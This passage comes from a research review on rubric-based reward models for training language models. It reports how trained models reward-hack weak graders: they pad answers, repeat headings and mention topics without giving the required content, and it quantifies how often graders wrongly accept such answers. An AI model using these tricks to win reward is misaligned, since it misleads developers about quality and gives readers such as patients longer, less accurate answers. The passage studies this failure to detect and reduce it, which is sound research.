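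Refinement improved accuracy among strong responses. The initial rubrics picked the better of two responses from Qwen3-8B only 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors, compared with 66.2% for responses from the weaker base model. Refinement with four strong pairs raised accuracy on the Qwen3-8B responses to 49.2%. Using four strong and diverse pairs raised it only to 47.9% but produced the better language model, so accuracy among strong responses cannot fully explain how well the language model performs.

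### No controlled comparison yet

No published comparison appears to hold both the underlying model and the training data fixed. Jiang and colleagues came close. They trained a rubric writer and a grader, both built on Qwen3-8B, from ordinary preference pairs, after a brief warm-up on rubrics and labels from stronger models. But they compared their system with existing versions of Skywork and ArmoRM rather than with the obvious control, Qwen3-8B with a scalar head trained on the same pairs.

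*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports steady gains from replacing a scalar reward model with rubrics during reinforcement learning. The grader was an unmodified Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and it wrote new criteria for each pair of responses it compared. The gains could come from the rubrics, the size of the grader or the side-by-side comparison.

Other recent work assumes that rubrics are useful and studies how best to write them. *RubricArmor* (2026) and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) each trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, and every rubric method they tried improved on the original models. Their baselines were other ways of generating rubrics, so neither shows how a scalar reward model would have done.

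### What long training does

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran rubric training long enough to see it go wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts with about 30 rubric criteria each, and ran a separate experiment on science prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the training responses. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the trained model's responses to a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's score served as the proxy reward and Claude's as the gold reward. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it was practical for occasional checks but not for training.

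The medical benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts and physician-written criteria. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46% by step 600. Neither benchmark shared prompts or criteria with the training data, although the subjects were similar.

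A gold judge that was always too strict would lower its whole curve by the same amount, but would not make the curve fall while the proxy rose. A judge whose errors changed with the responses could produce that pattern, and the experiment does not completely rule out such errors. The responses support reward hacking as the explanation. Late in training, many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. On the science prompts, every late response from the model trained without dropout ran to the length limit. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria, and Claude rejected nearly half of those.

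Yang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the fixed rubric. A prompt has the same criteria each time it comes up, and general ones such as "well-organised" recur across many prompts. If the language model learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary, it can satisfy this criterion wherever it appears, whatever else the answer contains, and each update then reinforces the habit. A criterion about one patient's dose is harder to exploit this way, because a trick that satisfies it will not work on other prompts.

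Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the score was still improving at the end.

The comparisons that favoured rubrics over scalar reward models used relatively short training runs. Viswanathan and colleagues made two passes through a fixed set of response pairs, and Gunjal and colleagues stopped after 300 steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, performance with their least refined rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, and it eventually fell even with the most refined ones. Rubrics that beat scalar models after moderate training may therefore still be overoptimised if training continues. The longer runs didn't include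 a scalar model, so it is unclear which design would fail first.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes the target at every step by randomly removing some of the rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. At least three criteria always remain, and the reward is the weighted sum of their scores. The main settings removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria. The grader still checks the full rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra grading. Testing always uses every criterion.

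All 16 responses to a prompt share the same random selection of criteria, or mask, within a step. GRPO learns from differences between these responses, so they need to be scored on the same criteria. In the refined medical rubric, response 1 beats response 2 by 25/27 to 22/27. If a separate mask for response 2 removed the three criteria it fails, which are worth 5 points, response 2 would score 22/22 and beat response 1. If both responses shared that mask, both would score 22/22 and tie on that step.

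Dropped criteria affect training through added noise. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a response's advantage is a sum of contributions, one for each criterion on which it differs from the group average. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, the expected advantage is multiplied by (1 − f), but standardisation cancels this scaling. Dropout also adds variance equal to f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared contributions.

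For example, suppose two responses each have an advantage of 6. One gets it all from a single heavily weighted criterion and the other gets 1 from each of six criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 3, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first response and only about 1.2 for the second. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier training signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

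The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

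The largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, while the reward on the training prompts stayed almost the same. The 8-billion-parameter model improved most on criteria that require substance, such as comparing findings or taking a patient's circumstances into account. In further medical tests, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

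Dropout works less well when criteria are similar, because if one is dropped, another can still reward the same trick. If three criteria express the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout at every model size and on both benchmarks.

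The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with independent dropout at about 50%. The 3-point gain comes from one run, which averaged 26.2%. The other averaged 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is more than twice the difference between those two runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

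Dropout also slows the decline but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. On HealthBench-Hard, the best score without dropout was 31.2%, higher than the average of 30.1% late in training with dropout. A developer who can regularly check scores with a gold judge could therefore do at least as well on that benchmark by stopping training at the peak without dropout.

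## How good the feature extractor has to be

Dropout and early stopping limit the damage from a grader's mistakes, but a more direct remedy is to use a grader that makes fewer of them. As with end-to-end reward models, a grader's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a model is trained on its scores.

### How training multiplies an error

The aggregation rule uses only the extractor's scores, so an error in a score changes the reward in proportion to the feature's weight. Go and colleagues print GPT-3.5's factuality scores for two answers that name the wrong painter of the Mona Lisa. A one-sentence answer naming Gian Lorenzo Bernini received the lowest score, equivalent to 1 out of 10. An answer naming "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" received the equivalent of 5 out of 10, but it also had two more sentences, about the painting's name and its "poetic" quality.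 At the fitted weight of 0.187, the four-point difference adds 0.21 to the reward. If the extra sentences raised the score, a language model could get a higher reward by padding its false claims.

Errors like this may be rare before optimisation but common after it. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses contain a trick that fools the grader, and that any response with the trick outscores every response without it. Best-of-n sampling then picks a response with the trick whenever the sample contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 15% at n = 16 and 92% at n = 256.

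Reinforcement learning can also pick up a trick from a single response. If one response in a GRPO group of 16 contains the trick and the other 15 receive equal, lower rewards, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small the extra reward. The update makes the trick more common in later groups. The advantage shrinks as the trick spreads, but it is still 1 when half the group uses it. The error rate can therefore be far higher by the end of training than the rate measured beforehand.

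### Larger extractors in compositional preference models

Go and colleagues tested whether a more capable extractor helps by keeping the 10,000 training comparisons fixed and swapping in Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. Agreement with the reference reward model and the win rate in best-of-n selection both improved steadily with size. GPT-3.5 did better still, winning 81.0% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 67.2% on SHP.

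The end-to-end baseline was built on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a much weaker model than GPT-3.5, and there was no end-to-end model built on GPT-3.5. On HH-RLHF, the feature-based model led this baseline by 22 points with GPT-3.5 as its feature extractor and by 15 with Flan-T5. On SHP, the leads were 11 and 2 points respectively. Most of the lead on SHP therefore came from the stronger language model, and an end-to-end model built on GPT-3.5 might have gained just as much.

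Go and colleagues also tracked the average feature scores as n increased. Readability rose less than detail and attention to context. Beyond a certain n, the context score rose faster, and it finished highest. They interpret this as pressure towards responses that take the context into account. However, the curve would look the same if selection favoured responses that the extractor scores too highly on context. Even so, a developer can see which score to check by hand, which isn't possible with an end-to-end model.

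### Counting undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured grader errors throughout reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric rewards on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Their reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different developer.

Before training, they compared possible graders with the majority verdict of these judges on the untrained model's responses. The table shows the percentage of all criteria on which each grader agreed with the judges, and the percentage that it wrongly accepted. It wrongly rejected the rest.

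| Grader | Agreed, medicine | Agreed, science | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |

A feature extractor's accuracy depends on more than its size. GPT-OSS-20B nearly matches a model six times as large, while Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly accepts about a third of all criteria. Wrong acceptances are more dangerous than wrong rejections because a language model can learn to cause them.

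Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one. Every 25 training steps, they collected responses to the same 300 test prompts and looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader accepted now but had not accepted 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

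For example, suppose a response gains credit for criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If all three judges reject the criterion with weight 2, the rate is 2/6, or 33%. If only two judges reject it, the rate is zero, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger language models did no better. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini on the medical prompts, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

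A grader with 83% agreement can be wrong about 39% of new credits at the first check because new credits are a small and unusual subset of all verdicts. For example, a model might start out failing 100 criteria and learn to meet 10 of them over 25 steps, while the grader wrongly accepts 8 of the other 90. The grader has judged 92 of the 100 correctly, but 8 of its 18 new credits, or 44%, are undeserved. If the model later learns to meet only 2 of 100 such criteria while the grader still wrongly accepts 8, the rate is 80%.

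The accuracy a grader needs therefore depends on how fast the language model is really improving. Wrong acceptances have to be rare compared with real gains, which usually become scarcer as training continues. This slowdown may explain part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the reward according to the reference judges rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and then stalled. But the number of undeserved credits also grew during training, so the slowdown doesn't explain all of the rise.

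Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong grader reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. The flat rate with GPT-OSS-120B is weaker evidence of exploitation than the rising rate with GPT-4o-mini, because ordinary disagreement between judges could also produce a steady rate of 15% to 28%.

A comparison with human experts adds to this doubt. On about 3,200 criteria in each domain, the reference judges scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with the experts that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the reference judges, so the reference judges are not necessarily right when the two disagree.

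GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 on the same test. Graders only four to six points apart in agreement with experts therefore differed greatly in how much they were exploited. The gap in agreement may look so small because the test responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had trained against these graders.

### Three kinds of grader failure

The four main runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. For each credit, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training grader and the reference judges and wrote a sentence describing the mistake. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples here are invented and concern the earlier question about ibuprofen and paracetamol.

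| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the maximum daily dose of both drugs | The maximum for paracetamol only |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen can make a stomach ulcer worse | "Ask a pharmacist first if you have stomach problems" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Warns people with kidney disease | A warning for people with liver disease |

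In each case, a language model can earn credit by mentioning a subject without giving the required information. A careful reader with little medical knowledge could catch all three mistakes by comparing the response with the criterion.

The grading prompt told every grader to accept a criterion only if the response met all its parts, with an exception for lists of examples. Even so, the most common specific mistake, at 33% of cases, was to check one required element and overlook another.

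The proportions of the three types barely changed during training and were similar in both domains and with both graders, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the other grader. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these are basic limitations of rubric grading rather than quirks of one model. But their method may exaggerate the similarity between domains. They told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each mistake, which would make medical and scientific errors look more alike.

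### Checks from outside the grader

The decline on HealthBench described earlier suggests that exploiting GPT-4o-mini made the language model worse. That might not have happened if GPT-4o-mini had only been stricter or more lenient than the reference judges. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the untrained model scored 21.4% on 1,000 of the benchmark's prompts. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised the score to 29.3%, but it then fell to 27.7%. Training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 31.9%, and it ended at 31.6%.

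Stopping the GPT-4o-mini run at its peak would have given about three quarters of the best gain achieved with GPT-OSS-120B. That may be good enough, since GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run. But each result comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Even a strong grader can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out what makes it worse.

To stop at the peak, a developer has to know when training has reached it. The training reward didn't show this, because it kept rising until the end, or nearly the end, of every run. Asking three reference judges about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal, the self-internalisation gap, that uses only the language model's own probabilities.

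The calculation has three steps:

1. Show the model the prompt together with the rubric, and sample 10 responses.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the same model gives these responses with the rubric, and then with the prompt alone.
3. Subtract the first average from the second, and average the result over 300 prompts.

The gap is normally negative, because the model is more likely to write these responses when it has the rubric. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11, which means the model without the rubric now behaves more like the model with it.

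Those responses are a useful target because the model follows rubrics well when it can read them. With the medical rubric in its prompt, even the untrained model received 75% of the available reward from the reference judges, and 25% without it. In the GPT-4o-mini run, the model's score without the rubric never rose above about 38% during training.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped improving midway through training. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and models of three sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% of reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

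Longer responses do not explain the pattern. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B, but only the GPT-OSS-120B run kept closing the gap. However, the signal cannot detect a bad rubric or a criterion that the model misinterprets, because it compares the model with its own attempt to follow the rubric.

### Can narrow questions make up for a weak grader?

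One argument for named features is that a grader can answer a narrow question more reliably than a broad one. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* makes this argument, reporting that language models were more accurate at deciding, for example, whether a response contained an apology than at rating it against a long safety policy.

The researchers tested graders of four sizes on 518 responses they had labelled themselves. The largest grader was comparable in size to GPT-4. The last two columns of the table show how often a flawed response outscored the ideal one after the researchers fitted the feature weights.

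| Grader | Training compute, relative to largest | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | Ranking errors, requests to refuse firmly | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The smaller graders were inaccurate even on narrow questions, and the extra-small one did worse than chance. The largest grader's lowest accuracy was 82.9%, on one of the broadest questions, whether a response was complete and accurate. Its accuracy was 99.1% on whether a response included a disclaimer. These figures are probably overestimates, because the researchers had adjusted the grading prompts by hand using the same labelled responses.

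The ranking errors are much lower than one might expect from the accuracies. Fitting the weights may partly explain this. The small grader was right only 8% of the time about whether a response added anything beyond a brief refusal, but if its scores still differ consistently between good and bad responses, fitting can reverse the sign of the weight so that the scores help with ranking. The responses in the ranking test also contained deliberate flaws, such as judgemental language, which made them easier to rank than responses with the subtle variations that appear during training.

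After reinforcement learning, unsafe content was about equally rare with graders of every size, but models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. This fits the last column of the table, since the smaller graders made most of their ranking errors on requests that the model should answer. The style of refusals was good with the smallest and largest graders but worse with those in between. The researchers suggest that the smallest graders mostly rewarded refusing, so the model learned to refuse well whether or not it should.

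Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help smaller graders. They built about 3,000 pairs, each containing an answer approved by clinicians and a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. Every grader chose the approved answer more often when it had the rubric, and the smallest graders improved most.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with four graders. The table gives the trained models' medical scores.

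| Grader during training | Rating guided by a rubric | Rating without a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter grader produced a better model with a rubric than the 32-billion-parameter grader did without one. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small graders approximate high-quality supervision and make results more consistent across grader sizes. The evidence for consistency is weak. Scores spanned 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, and the 7-billion-parameter grader also beat the two larger Qwen graders when all three had rubrics. Differences of a point or two may be noise.

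The experiment also gave each grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, so it did not test separate yes-or-no questions. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the best grader in this experiment, as their weak grader. It gave a separate verdict on each criterion, but the language model still learned to exploit it. Rubrics can therefore make a weak grader more useful for a while, but they do not make it safe for long training.

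Asking about one criterion at a time may not help much either. When Mahmoud and colleagues had graders judge each medical criterion in isolation instead of all at once, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Splitting compound criteria could help more, since a missed element caused a third of the undeserved credits, but they did not test this.

### Features that strong models still judge badly

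Better extractors help most when people can agree on the right answer and check it. The OpenAI researchers could label 518 responses themselves because an apology is easy to recognise. They warned that their method would be harder to apply to more subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

Judging research is an even harder case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them individually, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion, and 68% for revised judgements made with strong confidence. The final benchmark kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement to 77%.

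The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on general agentic benchmarks at the time. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. But the results give no sign that general progress has made models reliable judges of research proposals. The 60% also comes from the easier version of the test, in which the model compares two proposals side by side. A feature extractor usually has to score each response separately.

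A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to judge well. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might improve both sides' judgments. The test also asked for an overall preference, so it does not show whether asking narrower questions would help. Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals responded to the same research question, models seemed to focus too much on how well each one answered it. Narrower questions might reduce this possible weakness. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different research questions.

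## Quality that no feature measures

A better grader scores the listed features more accurately, but it cannot score unlisted ones. The term u in the error formula for compositional preference models represented this unmeasured quality. Leaving it out may matter little before optimisation, because responses that are good in one way tend to be good in others. Optimisation can break that link by improving the listed features at the expense of the unlisted ones.

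### When an incomplete proxy does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this trade becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each. An optimiser maximises a proxy that rises with some of those attributes and does not depend on the rest. A resource constraint prevents all the attributes from rising without limit, and each attribute has a minimum value. For a written response, the limited resource might be its length or the reader's attention.

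Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at one state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose an ignored attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the optimiser could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the optimiser could not have finished.

A floor may be harmless, so the second theorem adds two conditions. The first is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The second is that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Under these conditions, maximising the proxy brings utility down to any given level, however low, whichever optimisation method the developer uses. The first condition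 is also necessary. If it fails, an optimiser can maximise some incomplete proxy without this result.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the system starts at about (2, 2, 6.8, 6.8), and the optimiser raises revenue and engagement equally while lowering diversity and well-being equally.

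| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement start out scarce. It reaches its maximum of 20, then falls below its starting level while the proxy keeps rising. As the proxy gains its last tenth of a point, utility falls by almost two points. The utility curve has the same shape as the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured, although the model has no noise and measures every listed attribute perfectly.

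The floor of zero limits the damage in this example. Damage can be unlimited only if the ignored attribute can become far worse, as safety could if a medical answer recommended a lethal dose.

The theoretical model applies only loosely to language models. A weak language model can become more accurate and more complete at the same time, so the resource constraint may not matter until later in training. The theorems also describe optimisation at its limit, and best-of-16 sampling is far from that limit.

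### Whether an end-to-end model escapes

Both theorems cover any continuous proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. The proxy doesn't need named features or a weighted sum, so it can be a neural network with a scalar head. The theorems therefore apply to an end-to-end model unless it has learned the attribute that a feature list would have left out. It can learn that attribute only if the training pairs differ in it and the network doesn't learn a shortcut instead.

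Learning an attribute weakly helps only a little. If the proxy in the example gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two attributes, full optimisation would end with a utility of 15.5 instead of 14.1. If it gave them half the weight of the other two, utility would end at 19.0.

### A good grader and a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, their stronger grader. This grader gave relatively little undeserved credit, as measured by the exploitation rate. On 500 prompts, the three reference judges compared the trained model's responses with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

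The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both methods produced a majority winner, the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The same judges gave both sets of verdicts, so a weak judge cannot explain the conflict.

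The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better grader reduced the damage. In the four main runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Even in the best of these runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

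### Criteria that reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics give credit for. They used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts into presence criteria, which give credit for including something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, and absence criteria, which give credit for avoiding something, such as a false medical statement. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. It is easy to list facts that an answer should include, but much harder to list all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

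Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to a reward out of 100, and the second subtracts 0.2. If the trained model had failed every absence criterion, its reward would still have risen by about 9 points.

Over the same training run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but there was almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims.

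This affects how to interpret the fall in factual correctness, because the judges' instructions based that rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is wrong, a response with ten claims would contain one error and earn about a 5, while a response with fifty would contain five errors and earn a 1. A patient would read more false statements in the longer response, even though the error rate is the same in both.

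The judges' instructions also favoured concise answers. Judges were told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and to rate conciseness before giving an overall rating. Without such instructions, judges can favour long answers, which is why AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate. The 78.4% figure therefore depends partly on the instructions, and no human experts checked these comparisons.

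The evidence about presence criteria is also correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on rubrics with more absence criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. The problem may instead come from the weighted sum, which lets completeness compensate for errors.

The pattern was milder on HealthBench prompts. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.42 and the overall rating by 0.24. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a majority winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so they cannot explain why the responses themselves lost less quality. A more likely reason is that the responses grew less, to 3,444 characters.

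### Discovering features in the data

The random dropping of criteria that Yang and colleagues tested cannot solve this problem, because it adds nothing to an incomplete rubric. One way to fill the gaps is to search a dataset for features that people overlooked. The method in *Dataset Featurization*, by Bravansky and colleagues, has three stages:

1. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five features that set it apart.
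2. A program groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and discards any feature present in fewer than 5% of the texts.
3. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, tries to predict each text from a list of the features it has. The program builds the final set one feature at a time, always adding the one that improves these predictions most.

Bravansky and colleagues applied this to 1,000 preferred responses from each of HH-RLHF and SHP. They then fitted weights to GPT-4's scores for these features, as Go and colleagues had done with their 14 hand-written features. The table compares how well each set of features predicted human choices and how often its best-of-n selections won.

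| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 written by hand | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

The 14 discovered features matched the 14 hand-made ones on SHP but were 3.4 points less accurate on HH-RLHF. Using 50 discovered features nearly closed that gap. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 features raised accuracy by 2.1 points but cut the win rate by 13.5 points, so adding features does not necessarily lead to better responses being selected.

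The method saves human effort, but it is poorly suited to finding the features that optimisation will exploit. It selects features that help predict the text, whether or not people care about them. By default, it also discards any feature found in fewer than 50 of the 1,000 responses, including rare tricks that training could make common. Lowering the threshold would keep more rare features, but a dataset collected before training would still lack any fault that only training produces.

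### Revising rubrics during training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a reason to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it. At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy with only revenue and engagement is a good choice at first. They prove in their third theorem that optimising the most sensitive attributes raises utility for at least a short distance, as long as the optimiser does not waste resources. In the example, this holds until all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. After that, the developer has to stop or change the proxy.

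*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a rubric that misses a difference in quality. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any response saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses earn full marks, although one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid.

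Their method looks for such differences throughout training. For each prompt, the language model o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses. One response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from a control, which is either the starting model or the model from the previous step. o3-mini writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric does not cover, then removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria, and GRPO uses the longer rubric for that update.

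Rezaei and colleagues also derived a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do to a single update. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, then

size of the error in the update ≤ S × total weight of the unlisted criteria

where S measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's responses depend on its parameters. Adding a criterion that people care about, with the right weight, lowers this limit. Adding a mistaken criterion introduces a new error that the formula leaves out.

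They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics with various additions. One addition was a fixed requirement for a direct answer in a suitable tone, which Viswanathan and colleagues had added to every checklist. The last column comes from separate runs on science and mathematics prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
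| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With the fixed requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from pairs, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
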